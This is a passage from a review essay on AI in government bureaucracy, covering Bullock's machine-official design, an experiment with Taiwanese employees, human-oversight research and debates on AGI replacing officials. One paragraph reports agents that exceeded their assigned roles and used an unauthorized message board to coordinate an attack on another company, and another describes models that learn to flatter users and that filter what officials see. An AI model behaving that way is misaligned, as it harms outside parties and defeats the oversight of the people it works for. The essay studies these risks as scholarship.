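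Most organizations are probably somewhere in between, since many of their rules are unrelated. Suppose the 100 rules are split evenly among ten departments, and rules in different departments never interact. Each department then has 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to check, and the whole organization has 10,240. Dividing the work this way shortens the check far more than extra speed could. The example supports Bullock's belief in specialized posts better than it supports his claim that AI would cure rigidity. Even a complete check only shows what a change would do, and someone with the authority to make the change must still want it.

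### Discretion and the limits of a post

In an essay that cites Bullock's, Kim approached groups of AI systems through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recast a problem in data analysis as a game among many agents. Kim valued the approach but objected that it could not fully represent hierarchy. Equal players may all revise their rules at once, but a subordinate cannot freely revise a superior's. The objection is fair for games among equals but too broad as a criticism of game theory, which also models unequal players, such as an employer who sets the terms of a worker's contract.

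Kim also arranged organizations on a scale from perfect centralization to perfect decentralization. Weber's ideal type, as Bullock used it, is at the centralized end, and realistic bureaucracies are in the middle because their members, human or machine, have discretion. Kim doubted that any top authority could remove this discretion completely. If Kim is right, nobody can build the IBS in its pure form, and its designers would have to decide how much discretion to leave each machine official and how to stop it from taking more.

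Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had gone beyond their assigned roles and used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on another company. OpenAI had not organized the agents as a Weberian bureaucracy, so the comparison with Bullock's design is loose, but it suggests that assigning an agent a role does not ensure that the agent stays within it.

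The commenter who had brought up Moses was most worried about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Bullock replied that it was not yet clear how his structure could help with that problem, and that the contributions he could think of repeated arguments made elsewhere. This was a large concession, since in the essay he had hoped to control groups of "arbitrarily intelligent" systems. He did suggest that if superintelligence emerged from many narrow systems working together, their training, specialized tasks and the structure around them might still constrain it. That would depend on whether the limits of each post held as the systems got better at evading them.

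Bullock's later work relies less on structure alone. In their 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence and free societies, Bullock and colleagues proposed combining institutions that keep meaningful human oversight with robust technical safeguards and adaptable regulation.

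## Later experiments and arguments about human control

The 2022 article is mainly theoretical. Kim later tested related ideas about how employees respond to AI, using data that Bullock, Huang and Matthew Young had shared from an experiment on 1,200 people in Taiwan. Two chapters of Kim's dissertation report the results.

### An experiment with 1,200 Taiwanese employees

National Taiwan University ran the experiment online in September and October 2019 with a data company, EZChoice. Half of the participants worked in the public sector and half in the private sector. In each of 12 rounds, they compared a suspect's photograph with an image from a recording and decided whether both showed the same person. They could then change their answer. Before settling on a final answer, about 85% of them saw an AI system's prediction of how similar the faces were.

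The AI system was really an ordinary program with preset answers that made it look either accurate or inaccurate. Participants did not learn which of their own answers were right.

Before the first round, everyone read a short text that made either the participant or a supervisor responsible for the results. Some also read that AI improved an organization's performance, some read that AI harmed it, and the rest read nothing on the subject. The researchers assigned these texts at random.

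In Chapter 3, Kim examines whether working with AI changes people's opinion of it. Before and after the exercise, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with using AI for eight kinds of work, from operating machines to hiring and setting goals. Kim averaged the eight ratings and compared the change among people who had seen the AI's predictions with the change among those who had not, because opinions can also shift during an exercise for other reasons.

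Chapter 4 uses a yes-or-no question from the end of the exercise about whether respondents would use AI if their institution introduced it. About 86% said yes in each sector. Kim estimated how the texts affected this answer, allowing for age, education, sex, views on AI's usefulness, and other factors.

| Estimate (standard error) | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for AI, all participants, in points | 0.173 (0.044) | 0.021 (0.042) |
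| Extra change among those who worked with AI, in points | 0.027 (0.123) | 0.002 (0.118) |
| Effect of better news about AI on willingness to use it | −0.011 (0.114) | 0.067 (0.103) |
| Effect of being responsible oneself on willingness to use it | 0.662 (0.191) | 0.350 (0.169) |

The standard error measures uncertainty, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell apart from zero. The lower two rows come from a probit model, which estimates the chance of a yes, but their units are not percentages.

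Working with AI had no detectable effect on opinions in either sector. A modest effect is still possible, since the 95% range for public employees runs from about −0.21 to 0.27 points. Public employees became more favorable to AI whether or not they had its help, by about 0.18 points with it and 0.15 without. Kim's abstract nevertheless reports that public employees who had worked with AI were more likely than others to agree with its use. Their ratings were about 0.1 point higher on average, but 0.09 points of that gap existed before they saw any predictions. The chapter itself describes the result as a correlation, not a causal effect.

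Kim also expected AI to gain more support from staff than from managers, because managers have more discretion than a simple system can match. But in the public sector, support rose by 0.29 points among managers and 0.12 among staff. Again, working with AI made almost no difference to either group. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A matter of perspective*, had already found the larger rise among managers in the public-sector half of the data. The experiment could not assign people to be managers, so the difference may come from the kind of person who gets promoted.

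The clearest result was that people were more willing to use AI when they were responsible themselves than when a supervisor was. If an employee had an 80% chance of saying yes with a supervisor responsible, the estimate implies that making the employee responsible would raise it to about 93% in the public sector and about 88% in the private sector. The gap between the sectors is within the margin of uncertainty. Kim had expected private employees to be more willing when a supervisor was responsible, because they can lose their jobs more easily and might welcome a supervisor who took the blame. This experiment does not suggest that moving responsibility upward, for example to a chief AI officer, makes staff more willing to use AI, though an agency may have other good reasons to appoint one.

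Kim also predicted that bad news about AI would put off private employees more than public ones, and considers this supported by a graph in which public employees seem slightly more willing to use AI after bad news than after good. However, the effect of the news does not differ clearly from zero in either sector, and the difference between the two effects (−0.078) is only half its standard error. Kim suggests that public employees, secure in their jobs, feel a duty to deal with a risky technology on the public's behalf, which may be true of some of them, but the data do not show it.

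Randomly assigning texts to participants can show that responsibility changes what people say they would do, but not whether those who accept responsibility check the machine more carefully. Participants had no backlog of cases or manager who wanted it cleared, and nobody went to jail because of a wrong match. In a working office, officials may also have to use the system, and then it matters most whether they can reject its answers. The experiment could have provided some evidence on this, because participants chose whether to change an answer after seeing a prediction that might be wrong, but Kim's two chapters analyze participants' opinions instead.

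### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes by reviewing its output. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that required such review and argued that people generally could not perform the required oversight. The requirement could then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the reviewer. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suited the decision and that the planned oversight worked, and then to submit both claims to public review.

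In a later experiment, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), whose work Kim cites, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their own professional judgment, rather than simply deferring to the system, and explanations did not increase their trust. Such reviewers may well catch an error that looks wrong to a professional, but are less likely to catch one that confirms what they already believed. A system that has learned from the profession's past decisions may make many errors of that second kind.

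One remedy is for reviewers to reach their own view before they see the machine's output, as the Taiwanese participants did. But this takes nearly as long as deciding the case without a machine, so an agency that adopted AI to save time will be reluctant to require it.

### AI as part of the structure

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* places the fault in the design of the system and of the organization around it. Its authors, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility drains away between people and machines. They deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable, and set three conditions for using it:

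- The agency keeps clear and just lines of human accountability.
- People whose work AI supports can verify that it is functioning correctly.
- The agency introduces AI only where it does not weaken either purpose of a bureaucracy: carrying out the law legitimately, and stewardship, which means preserving the state's ability to serve the public in the long run.

In their framework, Schmitz and Bryson accept the 2022 article's premise that Weber's structure can govern AI, but reject the idea of a machine official. They keep AI systems out of the chain of responsibility because these systems do not respond to penalties as people do.

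Their third condition covers risks that checks on individual decisions would miss. Officials' different moral outlooks help an agency correct itself, and the agency loses this variety if one kind of system replaces many officials. It may also come to depend on a supplier that goes bankrupt or loses interest in the product.

The framework's conditions are demanding and, applied strictly, would forbid many systems that agencies would like to buy. That seems reasonable if the alternative is a reviewer who is there mainly to take the blame. The line of accountability to the benefits supervisor who can check only 1% of the machine's decisions is clear but hardly just. The evidence on reviewers also raises a problem for the second condition, because an official who can inspect a system may still miss errors that look plausible.

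### When the machine controls what superiors see

Reviewers' work is harder if the machine also selects the evidence. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses imperial China to examine this problem. The emperor had the final say but could not read every report, so the people who handled the reports held much of the real power.

Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some stayed silent, and he later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. The others learned not to contradict him, and the emperor lost a source of honest information. Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military orders because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained authority to move some reports forward and delay others, and eventually had more power than the chancellor.

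Niu sees similar openings in AI systems that stand between decision-makers and the files. Developers tune many models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. A system that searches the records influences what an official reads, and one that drafts the decision makes it easier for the official to sign the draft than to check it. The comparison with Zhao Gao is strained, since he set out to frighten his colleagues. The Tang messengers are a closer match, because the emperors gave them their role for speed and did not foresee the political consequences.

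Niu accepts the 2022 article's premise that machines will work beneath people who hold formal authority, but disagrees about whether that position gives those people control. Weber's political master faced experts who might disagree with each other, whereas a minister whose whole department uses one system to summarize the files may hear only one version.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024. Fewer AI failures became public in countries with more capable and more digitized governments, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suggests that such governments absorb failures internally, so fewer become political issues. But they may simply have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

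The proposed remedy is to deliberately slow some decisions and keep records that an auditor can use. An agency would log which evidence the system displayed and omitted, which options it offered, and what happened when an official objected. These logs would add to the article's case for written records, because an ordinary file contains the documents people used and rarely lists those they never received.

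### Better justifications or better decisions

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. In an essay for the magazine *Pax Machina*, Caputo describes bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and argues that AI could improve all these functions and make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine. Caputo accepts the 2022 article's premise that bureaucracy will survive powerful AI, and thinks it may even grow, but puts less emphasis on the article's worry that managers will lose control.

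Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo describes what agencies can do but leaves out what the people in them want. Broughel's main example is American rulemaking. An agency must publish a proposed rule, let the public comment and explain its final choice, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. Detailed comments used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and something to say about it. AI lets anyone write them with little effort. Even before generative AI, the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet rules were fabricated. If agencies start to discount all comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to send any.

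Agencies can use the same tools to write more convincing explanations for decisions they reached on other grounds, which would make the agencies look more accountable without changing what they do. The 2022 article extends existing accountability from people to machines, but Broughel rejects the premise that this accountability already works well enough to extend.

Caputo answers that Congress, the courts and the public could use AGI to oversee agencies directly, but agrees that legal reform is probably necessary too. Their AI systems could find a misused statistic or an ignored comment more easily than a motive that nobody had written down. Broughel would hold agencies accountable for outcomes, which are harder to fake. That suits the benefits office, where an auditor can count the eligible people it refused, better than it suits a regulation whose effects take 20 years to appear.

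Broughel's own evidence also suggests that comments can affect rules under the present process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 program offices, and almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive change in final rules. The danger is that comments produced with little effort will damage a procedure that sometimes works.

### Why AGI would not remove the politics

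In May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi challenged the idea that AGI could replace human bureaucrats. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, criticizes Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who had suggested that a single vast AGI system might complete all of an agency's tasks, or that separate AGI agents might weigh choices dispassionately and more predictably than people do. Bullock and his co-authors also warned of drawbacks, but their suggestions went much further than the 2022 article, which described machines as too limited to work without other decision-makers.

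Farrell and Shalizi object that much of a bureaucracy's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, the American agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A computer can find the best plan once someone has decided how much each goal counts, but that decision is political. Officials at every level face such choices and settle many of them by adjusting to one another, without orders from the top.

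This argument does not depend on how capable the machine is, so it is more durable than Farrell and Shalizi's points about the weaknesses of current models. But it shows only that people must choose the goals. A few people at the top could still set the priorities and leave millions of cases to machines. Their best answer to this is that new conflicts between goals keep appearing in particular cases, and the people at the top will not see them unless someone lower down notices.

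Bullock, Huang and Kim doubt that a model would reliably notice an unusual case. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, even when that makes them worse on rare cases. A human official who meets a strange case may reconsider what the rule means, while a model may apply the pattern it has learned with unwarranted confidence and give no warning. Berliner, whom they cite, similarly argues that AI is good at grouping common opinions in public comments but poor at spotting the single unexpected one that an agency needs to hear.

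AI would not necessarily settle the struggle between superiors and subordinates either. Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders turn to AI-written reports instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect subordinates to write documents that make the reports flattering. They also see uses for AI, such as translating between the jargons of the American armed services, though a smooth translation may hide a difference in how two services operate.

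Like the 2022 article, Farrell and Shalizi draw on Simon and assume that both people and machines have limits. They reject the idea that AI is an agent and describe a large model as a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy, that reduces a complicated world to a usable summary. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the article's case for supervision requires only that a machine's decisions can surprise people, whether or not it has motives of its own.

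They guess that AI will make bureaucracy less controllable than enthusiasts hope and critics fear, partly because nobody can say exactly what a model leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades, and grain elevator owners mixed good grain with poor so that the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but had difficulty explaining how. A claimant treated badly because of a model could likewise have a right to appeal but no way of saying what went wrong.
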